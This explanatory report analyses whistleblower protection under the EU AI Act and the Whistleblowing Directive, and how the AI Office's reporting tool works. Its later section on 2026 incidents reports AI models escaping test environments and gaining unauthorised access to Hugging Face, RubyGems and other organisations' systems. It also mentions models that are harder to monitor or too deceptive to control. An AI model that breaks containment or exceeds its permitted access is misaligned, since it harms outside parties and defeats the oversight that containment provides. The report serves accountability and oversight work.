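# Whistleblower protection under the EU AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

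## What does EU law promise someone who reports a breach of the AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. Some ban particular uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. Others bind the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Act's scope clause, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), the Act covers a Californian company that sells a model in the EU just as it covers a French one.

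Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from such models. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers and has had the power to enforce the rules against them since 2 August 2026.

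Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company follows these rules, because they cannot see how well it guards a model or what its internal tests found. Its staff often can. Koivula and Koch made this case in a 2025 guide for potential whistleblowers. Santeri Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies. To protect such insiders, EU lawmakers extended an existing law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive.

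The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies and authorities directly in every member state. The Whistleblowing Directive binds the member states, each of which had until 17 December 2021 to pass a national law carrying it out, a step known as transposition. An employee in Ireland who loses a job over a report will therefore rely on Irish law. The Directive sets the minimum that national law must provide, and member states may go further.

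### Article 87 and its start date

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence, connects the two laws. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya published as *Article 87*, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to "the protection of persons reporting such infringements". The Directive determines who qualifies, where they may report and what their employer may not do.

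Article 87 also has no start date of its own. Under the Act's timetable, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. One exception is the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 87 is in a different chapter and none of the exceptions cover it, so it applies from 2 August 2026. Providers of general-purpose models therefore had duties under the Act for a full year before Article 87 protected staff who might report a breach of those duties.

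The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the AI Act's timetable. It is best known for postponing the main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its Article 1, point 40, rewrites some of the exceptions in Article 113 and adds a new one, but leaves the general application date unchanged. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) likewise notes that the Omnibus does not move the date of any obligation it does not specifically address. Article 87 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus still affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company cannot infringe a high-risk rule that does not apply yet.

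The extent of protection before August 2026 was disputed. When the Commission opened its whistleblower tool, an online channel for reports to the AI Office, on 24 November 2025, it warned users that the Directive would protect reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission added that some AI matters might already fall under the Directive through product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes a blunter line from the Commission's guidance, that there was "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer for breaching non-disclosure agreements". Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) puts the Commission's position more softly, as meaning that protection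 would "not automatically apply".

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) disagreed on the law, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, a category the Directive already covered. AIWI nevertheless told insiders in the same post that they would have no legal protection from retaliation in the EU until August 2026, so it was evidently not encouraging anyone to risk their job by relying on that argument.

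That caution was sensible, because Article 2 of the Directive covers product safety only for breaches of the EU acts listed in its Annex. Six later laws had amended the Directive by the end of 2024, and the AI Act is not among them. AIWI might have had a stronger argument under another part of Article 2, which covers breaches "relating to the internal market", since the AI Act's first stated purpose is to improve how that market functions. The question may still matter to someone who reported in early 2026 and suffers for it now. They might also rely on Article 6 of the Directive, under which a reasonable belief that the information fell within the Directive's scope is enough, although the Commission's public warning would make that belief harder to defend.

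### Who qualifies, and for reporting what

Suppose an engineer works in Dublin, on an Irish contract, for the provider of a model with systemic risk. The company released the model in spring 2026. In September the engineer discovers that dozens of outside contractors can copy the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) without any check. She reports it, and a month later the company dismisses her.

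The rule at stake, which Koivula and Koch also chose for their illustration, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to the entire life of the model (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

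The model's release date matters because Article 111, reprinted in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the engineer's company had released its model in 2024, its lawyers could argue that weak security was not yet a breach. She would then have to rely on a reasonable belief that the duty already applied, or on the Directive's protection for reporting breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

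The engineer easily qualifies for protection under Article 4 of the Directive, which covers far more people than permanent staff. It also covers freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers and the employees of contractors and suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work. Former staff are protected too, as are job applicants who learned something during recruitment. The protection extends to people who help with the report, and to colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work because of it. Koivula and Koch add that only a human being can count as a helper, so a support organisation has no protection in that role. They also note that the reporter's citizenship is irrelevant as long as EU law governs the working relationship.

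Article 5 of the Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful under the covered EU rules or that defeats their object or purpose. If unguarded weights fall below an "adequate" level of security, the company's failure to guard them is an unlawful omission. The reference to purpose would help the engineer if the company had adopted a strict access policy and then exempted every contractor from it. Koivula and Koch read that reference as making attempts to get round the letter of the law reportable too. An employer might argue that "infringements", the word used in Article 87, is narrower than the Directive's "breaches". Reportable information includes reasonable suspicions and attempts at concealment, so the engineer does not need a complete case.

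The engineer also does not need to be right. Article 6 requires her to have reasonable grounds, at the time of the report, to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. If the AI Office investigates and concludes that other controls made up for the open access, she keeps her protection, provided that what she saw gave her good reason to think otherwise. Access logs would probably be enough, but a workplace rumour probably would not. Someone who knowingly reports false information has no protection and faces penalties under Article 23. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as someone who signed their report.

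The word "adequate" makes all this less comfortable than it sounds. Security engineers disagree about what is adequate, and a company can always produce an expert who is satisfied. The reasonable-grounds test is what keeps that disagreement from deciding whether the engineer has protection. (Whether staff can safely report a danger that breaks no rule is a harder matter, which a later section takes up.)

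### Where the report may go

The engineer may report inside the company, to a public authority, or to both at once. Article 10 allows external reporting either after an internal report or directly. Under Article 7, member states are to encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but doing so is optional. *AI in the workplace*, by the law firm Freshfields, similarly recommends that employers encourage the use of internal channels. An employer that made an internal report compulsory would be limiting a right that Article 10 grants, and might face penalties under Article 23 for hindering reports.

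Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what they are doing about it within three months of acknowledging it. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. In Ireland, external reports can go to the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner or to "prescribed persons", public bodies that each cover their own field. Ireland had not designated a prescribed person for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025.

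However, the AI Office enforces Article 55, not the company or the Irish Commissioner. Article 5 of the Directive defines external reporting as a report to a competent authority, and a competent authority as a national one. On those definitions alone, a report to the AI Office would be neither internal nor external. But under Article 6(4), people who report to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices or agencies qualify for protection "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". This covers reports to the AI Office, because the AI Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, which is an EU institution.

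Koivula and Koch were more cautious. Writing before the Commission's tool existed, they thought that direct reports to EU authorities were likely possible but that "the strongest protections will likely come from reporting through national authorities", which could then refer cases upwards. Their advice looks too pessimistic about retaliation, because Article 6(4) treats the two routes equally. It holds up better for other protections. The Directive requires member states and their authorities to meet deadlines (Article 11), keep the reporter's identity secret (Article 16) and provide practical assistance (Article 20). The AI Office's own commitment to confidentiality, described on the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, is voluntary.

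The national route also has a drawback. Article 11 would require the Irish Commissioner to pass the engineer's report on to a body with the power to act, and the weights would remain open to copying in the meantime. The Directive does not prevent the engineer from sending the same report to both Dublin and Brussels, which seems the better choice in her position.

A disclosure to the press or the public has much narrower protection. Article 15 covers it if the person first reported externally, with or without an internal report, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline. The Directive's text requires that external report, although Koivula and Koch describe an unanswered internal one as sufficient. It is not entirely clear whether silence from the AI Office would count, because Article 15 refers to reports made under the chapter on national channels, but Article 6(4) suggests that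 it would. Filing a copy of the report through a national channel in Dublin would remove the doubt.

Article 15 also allows a person to go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as "a risk of irreversible damage". The engineer has a fair argument here, since a company cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. She may also go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence. If a court later finds her grounds unreasonable, she loses protection for the disclosure, so an external report is much safer unless the danger is pressing.

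### What the employer may not do

Article 19 requires member states to prohibit every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, a bad reference, non-renewal of a temporary contract, harm to a person's reputation on social media, and referral to a psychiatrist. It also lists blacklisting. Because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, an informal agreement not to hire someone could end a career.

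The engineer's company may answer that it dismissed her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. She did attach an internal security review containing trade secrets to her report. Under Article 21, a person who reports in line with the Directive does not breach any restriction on disclosure, and incurs no liability for the report, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. If the company sues over the trade secrets, the engineer can rely on her report to have the case dismissed.

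The protection covers only information necessary to reveal the breach. The security review qualifies because it shows the open access. If she had also sent the method for training the company's next model, which has no bearing on who can copy the current one, ordinary law would govern that part of the disclosure and the company could take legal action against her for it. Article 21 also protects her from liability for how she acquired or accessed the information, unless doing so was a criminal offence in its own right. Opening a file that her job gave her access to is therefore protected, but breaking into a colleague's account to get it may well not be.

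The company might instead call the dismissal a restructuring. In most employment disputes, the employee would struggle to prove the managers' real motive, but Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof. Once the engineer establishes that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the report was the reason for it. The company must then prove that it had "duly justified grounds". A court might accept a restructuring plan that already included her post before she made the report, but would be less likely to accept one drawn up the week after.

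A company has an obvious answer to the presumption if it can show that it never knew of the report, and confidential reporting to an authority is designed to keep the company from knowing. An engineer who reported only to the AI Office, under a pseudonym, would first have to prove that the report was hers and then counter the company's claim that it did not know. It would therefore help her to keep the acknowledgement of receipt and any evidence that managers had begun to suspect her.

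The Directive entitles a whistleblower to interim relief while her case is running and, if she wins, to remedies and full compensation for the damage. The details depend on national law. Koivula and Koch mention reinstatement and full back pay, but the Directive does not specify either. Member states must also set penalties for employers who retaliate against whistleblowers or bring vexatious lawsuits against them.

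Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" may waive or limit the rights that the Directive grants, including an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. If the engineer signed such an agreement on her first day, along with a promise never to discuss security with outsiders, she keeps her right to report the open weights and to seek a remedy for her dismissal.

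## How does the AI Office's whistleblower tool work, and what can the Office do with a report?

In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook providers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement the same day, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They considered the existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own reporting channel. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including response deadlines, the option of going public and clarity about trade secrets.

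Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had campaigned for such a channel too. According to its *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, it had been unclear whether insiders could safely take concerns about the most powerful models to the Office. The Commission opened the tool on 24 November 2025 and met the chairs' requests for deadlines and anonymity, which it could do on its own authority. It could not decide when a person may go public or reveal trade secrets, because those rights depend on the Whistleblowing Directive and national law.

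### Who may report, and what

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or to certain AI systems the Office supervises, so being a customer is not enough. This group largely matches the one the Directive protects. The Commission's guidance, quoted by Creatives Unite, includes former employees and shareholders, and AIWI adds contractors and suppliers.

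The Office invites reports of breaches of the AI Act and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone unsure whether a practice is unlawful can therefore still report it, although the Directive may not protect them.

People outside the EU, such as an employee in San Francisco, can also use the tool, but the Directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their contract. AIWI compares the arrangement to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gave 20% of its rewards in 2021 to people outside the United States. The comparison is not exact, because the AI Office pays no rewards. It can offer an American confidentiality and technical expertise, and it has the power to act against the company.

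AIWI adds that some US insiders may also gain protection through the SEC if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises anyone considering it to consult a lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

### From submission to feedback

Suppose the engineer in Dublin reports the unguarded weights on Monday 7 September 2026. She can write in any official EU language and chooses English. She attaches the internal security review and leaves out her name. The form appears to be on Integrity Line, a commercial reporting platform, judging by the address in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

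The tool has a secure inbox where the Office can ask a whistleblower questions and she can answer without identifying herself. An anonymous whistleblower needs to keep checking it, because the Office has no other way to reach her.

Accounts differ on how soon the Office must confirm that it has received the report. Pingen says within seven working days, which would be by Wednesday 16 September. AIWI says within seven days, which would be by Monday 14 September and would match the Directive's deadline for national authorities. Pingen's wording is more specific, and AIWI may have left out the word "working", so the engineer should not conclude anything from a lack of confirmation before the 16th.

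The Office then has 14 working days from the report, in this case until Friday 25 September, to say whether it is competent to handle the matter. If it is not, it can refer the case to a national channel. It should be competent here, because her report concerns Article 55.

The Office must give a whistleblower feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. For the engineer, that means by early December 2026, or early March 2027 at the latest. The Office does not have to have fixed the problem by then. Her company dismisses her in October, about two months before the earlier deadline.

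### Who sees the report

According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Pingen also mentions certified encryption and restricted access to reports within the Office. The European Commission refers to documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities.

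AIWI calls this commitment "unprecedented for EU-level bodies" because the Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the Directive imposes only on national authorities. AIWI considers the resulting channel better than the Commission's channel for reports about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two EU laws on large online platforms.

AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies and communications, so it is not a neutral judge of the tool. It discloses this in the same post and describes its role as limited. It also admits that it cannot verify the protections in practice. Its point about voluntary adoption is legally sound, but a good written policy is weak evidence of how the Office will treat a sensitive report.

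Confidentiality is harder to maintain if the Office opens a formal case, because a company under investigation normally has the right to see the evidence against it. The Commission's draft procedural rules for its cases about AI systems include safeguards on access to the file. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports those safeguards, but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such third parties would include whistleblowers. The draft rules do not cover cases about models, so they would not apply to the engineer's report.

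### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, and both require complainants to identify themselves. The first, the AI Act Complaint Tool, is open to individuals and organisations under Article 85 of the Act, according to the European Commission. The second is for downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on another company's model. They must email a signed form with reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

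| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes, if the person wishes |
| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

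The complaint tool expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A consumer group that suspects a company of guarding its model badly therefore cannot use the tool, and it can use the downstream channel only if it has built a product on the model. The group can still write to the Commission, but the formal channels for complaints about models are open only to insiders and business customers. Insiders are much more likely than business customers to know how a company guards its weights.

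The complaint tool and part of the whistleblower tool depend on which AI systems the Office supervises. An AI system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that generates its answers. The original Act gave the Office powers over a system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 made the Office solely responsible for these systems and extended that responsibility to other systems.

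Latvijas Banka lists two main groups of AI systems that the Office now supervises. The first is systems whose developer also provides the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. The second is systems integrated into a very large online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT belongs to both groups because it runs on OpenAI's own models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If a Polish start-up builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Polish authorities generally still supervise the tool, and the start-up's staff should report to them.

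### What the Office can do with a report

The Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, including through access to source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said a recall was possible "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

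In the engineer's case, the Office could ask the company which accounts can copy the weights and compare the answer with the security review she attached. Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so her document would be useful even if the company's reply looked complete. However, a very specific question could reveal that someone had talked, so the Office might do better to include it in a general questionnaire to several providers.

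None of these powers would get the engineer her job back, because that is a matter for Irish law. The Office has no "powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation", although Blueprint for Free Speech refers to them.

The Office first used its power to demand information on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright, but dates them to 1 September. Mätzler is probably the better source for the date, as a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU.

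The Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely about incidents in which their AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems. It sent them requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes each company had made in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

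The first formal proceedings under the Act's rules for general-purpose models could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

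The Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, while a New York Times report that Uuk summarised in October put the AI safety unit at about 40. In their 2025 statement, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also urged the Commission to hire faster and, like the UK's AI Security Institute, to approach leading researchers directly and pay them well above normal government rates.

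Three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk covered in November. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Insider reports are one inexpensive way to check them, but staff still have to read the evidence, question the company and perhaps test the model. A unit of about 40 people can do that for only a few cases at a time.

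Public information doesn't show how much insiders use the tool. The European Commission's page on the tool gives no count of reports, and press accounts link the questions sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with publicly known incidents, without mentioning a whistleblower. The Office may still have received useful reports, because announcing that a case began with a tip could expose the person who sent it. Publishing an annual total would carry much less risk. Article 27 of the Directive already requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on reports to national authorities, where they have them, and the AI Office could publish the same figures for its own tool.

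## Which safety concerns can lab staff report with protection?

The Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU rules, but some dangers involve no breach. Suppose a researcher at the engineer's company, also on an Irish contract, is helping to build its next model. The company has run every test the law requires and recorded the results honestly. He still believes that the model will deceive people too well for anyone to control it, and that the company should stop. This danger could be far worse than badly guarded weights, but he cannot name a rule that the company has broken.

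A lab employee worried about a danger that breaks no rule can still use the AI Office's tool, because the Office invited reports of such dangers when it launched the tool. The European Commission's page for the tool uses a narrower phrase, "harmful practices or other violations". The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that the Office can assess a concern and give feedback on it even if it turns out not to involve a violation.

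However, an invitation on a web page cannot extend the Directive's protection, which still requires a breach or a reasonable belief in one. If the company identifies the researcher and dismisses him, he may have to rely on whatever extra protection Irish law offers.

In June 2024, before the tool existed, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

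### How much of the gap the law closes

The AI Act has since made some of those risks a legal matter. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. A danger that a provider has ignored is therefore often a breach as well. For example, "This model could help someone build a weapon" describes only a danger, but "Our tests suggested that this model could help someone build a weapon, and we released it without safeguards" describes a likely breach of Article 55. It helps for a report to include the provider's failure to act as well as the danger, provided that both are true.

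The researcher's company assessed the risk and found it acceptable, which makes his concern harder to report. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025), companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. He could report that the criteria are indefensible or that the company misapplied them. If he only weighs the same evidence differently, he probably has no breach to report.

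The reasonable-grounds test covers reasonable mistakes about the law as well as the facts. The researcher keeps his protection if he reasonably but mistakenly believes that Article 55 forbids the company to continue. Believing that the law ought to forbid it is not enough, and an email admitting that "none of this is illegal" would hurt his case.

He might also argue that the company is defeating the purpose of the rules. This argument is strongest when the company is evading them, for example by testing a model without internet access and then connecting it the day after the tests end. It is weaker when the company's conduct is dangerous but not evasive. The Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health and safety, so if defeating them were enough, almost any dangerous use of AI would be a breach. A court is unlikely to read the Directive that broadly.

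Some concerns fall outside the AI Act but under another law that the Directive covers, such as data protection or product safety law. Others are covered by neither the AI Act nor the Directive. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Koivula and Koch note that the Directive also excludes national security matters, particularly defence procurement. An employee troubled by a military contract may therefore have very little protection under EU law.

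### Models that the company keeps to itself

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect reports about risks that arise solely from internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model it has not released. This leaves a lot of activity in doubt. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Companies also now use unreleased models to help build their successors.

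The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on its wording, reproduced by Osborne Clarke. For AI systems, Article 2(1) covers placing a system on the market and "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of the system in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

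Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concedes that some of this wording seems unambiguous, but argues that the Act can still apply. Staff usually use a model as part of a system with access to code, computing power and company data, and the company puts that system into service when its staff in the EU start using it. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the system goes into service. The duties for models would then apply from the first internal use. Apollo Research likewise reads Article 2(8) as excluding only what happens before any deployment, internal or external.

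The main weakness of this argument is another sentence in Recital 97, quoted in a footnote by Pistillo, which exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would cover a model that summarises meetings, but perhaps not one that writes most of the code for a commercial product. The Commission's guidelines, as summarised by Freshfields, also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. A model that designs the company's next model is harder to classify. It is also hard to describe a model used only in San Francisco as put into service in the EU.

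A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. He acknowledges that EU data protection law supports a broader reading, since it interprets scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work. Even so, a company would struggle to show that research was the sole purpose of a model it also intends to sell.

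A separate argument relies on duties that apply throughout a model's life. Article 55 refers to risks from development as well as from release and use. Companies that sign the Code recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks at every stage, including development before release. They also promise a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with the question of internal deployment, because a duty to prepare a model for release does not show that the Act covers a model its developer will never release.

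The lifecycle argument is strong for a model on its way to the EU market. If the researcher learns in December that the company will release its model in January without the required assessment, he can report this because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen. The argument may also apply to an unreleased version of a model already on sale, because the Code generally treats a model's versions together when assessing systemic risk. It is weakest for a separate model that the company intends to keep to itself. Someone reporting on such a model would have to rely on Pistillo's argument, which no court has tested.

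### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. In July, OpenAI was testing models for cybersecurity skills when they broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this notification, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The notification does not prove that OpenAI accepts their view of the law, because under the Code a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident.

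OpenAI did not formally report another incident, which involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

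The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, as Euractiv acknowledges in its article on the missing RubyGems report, although the headline treats the omission as a failure to follow EU rules. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies should report within five days of learning that their model was involved. A failed attempt might be only a near miss, but an employee with logs of a successful attack would have good grounds to report the company's silence as a breach.

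Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official argued that this had happened in the Hugging Face incident, which Euronews reported had affected customers in the EU.

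Scannell has the stronger argument on Article 2(8) alone, because it contains no exception for escapes that affect the EU market. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit an accident, since the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory fits Article 55's reference to development, especially if the models were versions of ones already on the market or on their way there.

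This uncertainty is less damaging to a whistleblower than it sounds. Suppose an employee in Dublin tells the AI Office that a flaw in a test environment could let a model reach the internet. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked in its first information requests whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. An employee who knows this can reasonably believe that the Act covers containment, even if a court later agrees with Scannell. The company would respond by quoting the official's remark about the testing phase. That response would be much weaker after a model had escaped, so the employee's protection is least secure before an escape, when a warning would be most useful.

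### Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice

The Code comes closer to protecting reports of danger. In Measure 8.3, companies promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". One listed sign of this culture is "not retaliating in any form" against a person "publishing or providing information" from their work "to competent authorities about systemic risks stemming from their models". The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The measure does not require a breach, so it would cover the researcher.

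The drafting is poor, though. It is unclear whether "publishing" includes going to the press or only sending information to authorities. "Competent authorities" should include the AI Office, which supervises these models, but other parts of the Code name the Office separately from national authorities, so a company could argue that the term excludes it.

Another sign is "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy". This refers to the company's own policy. The measure does not mention the AI Office's channel, which opened four months after the Commission published the Code. The AI Whistleblower Initiative expected that companies would need to tell employees about the channel. Article 9 of the Directive is a better legal basis for that duty than the Code's measure, because it requires companies with internal reporting channels to give clear information about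 reporting to national authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies.

The Commission's August 2025 list of the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta declined to sign.

A worker could not enforce Measure 8.3 directly. The Code is voluntary, the promise not to retaliate concerns a company's duties under the Act, and the text lists the ban on retaliation as one of several "examples of indicators". The Commission could treat retaliation as evidence that a company manages risk badly, but that would not reinstate a dismissed worker. A worker would have a stronger claim if the company had copied the promise into its employment contracts, because a national court might then enforce it as a contract term. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code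 of Practice* (October 2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, concentrates on who inside a company is responsible for risk and treats Measure 8.3 in less depth.

### Two American standards

In the US, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the proposal, note that US law has used the same standard for federal government employees for decades and that courts applying it have not required a catastrophe.

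California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a much higher threshold for protection. By one account, it protects a safety disclosure only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law itself.

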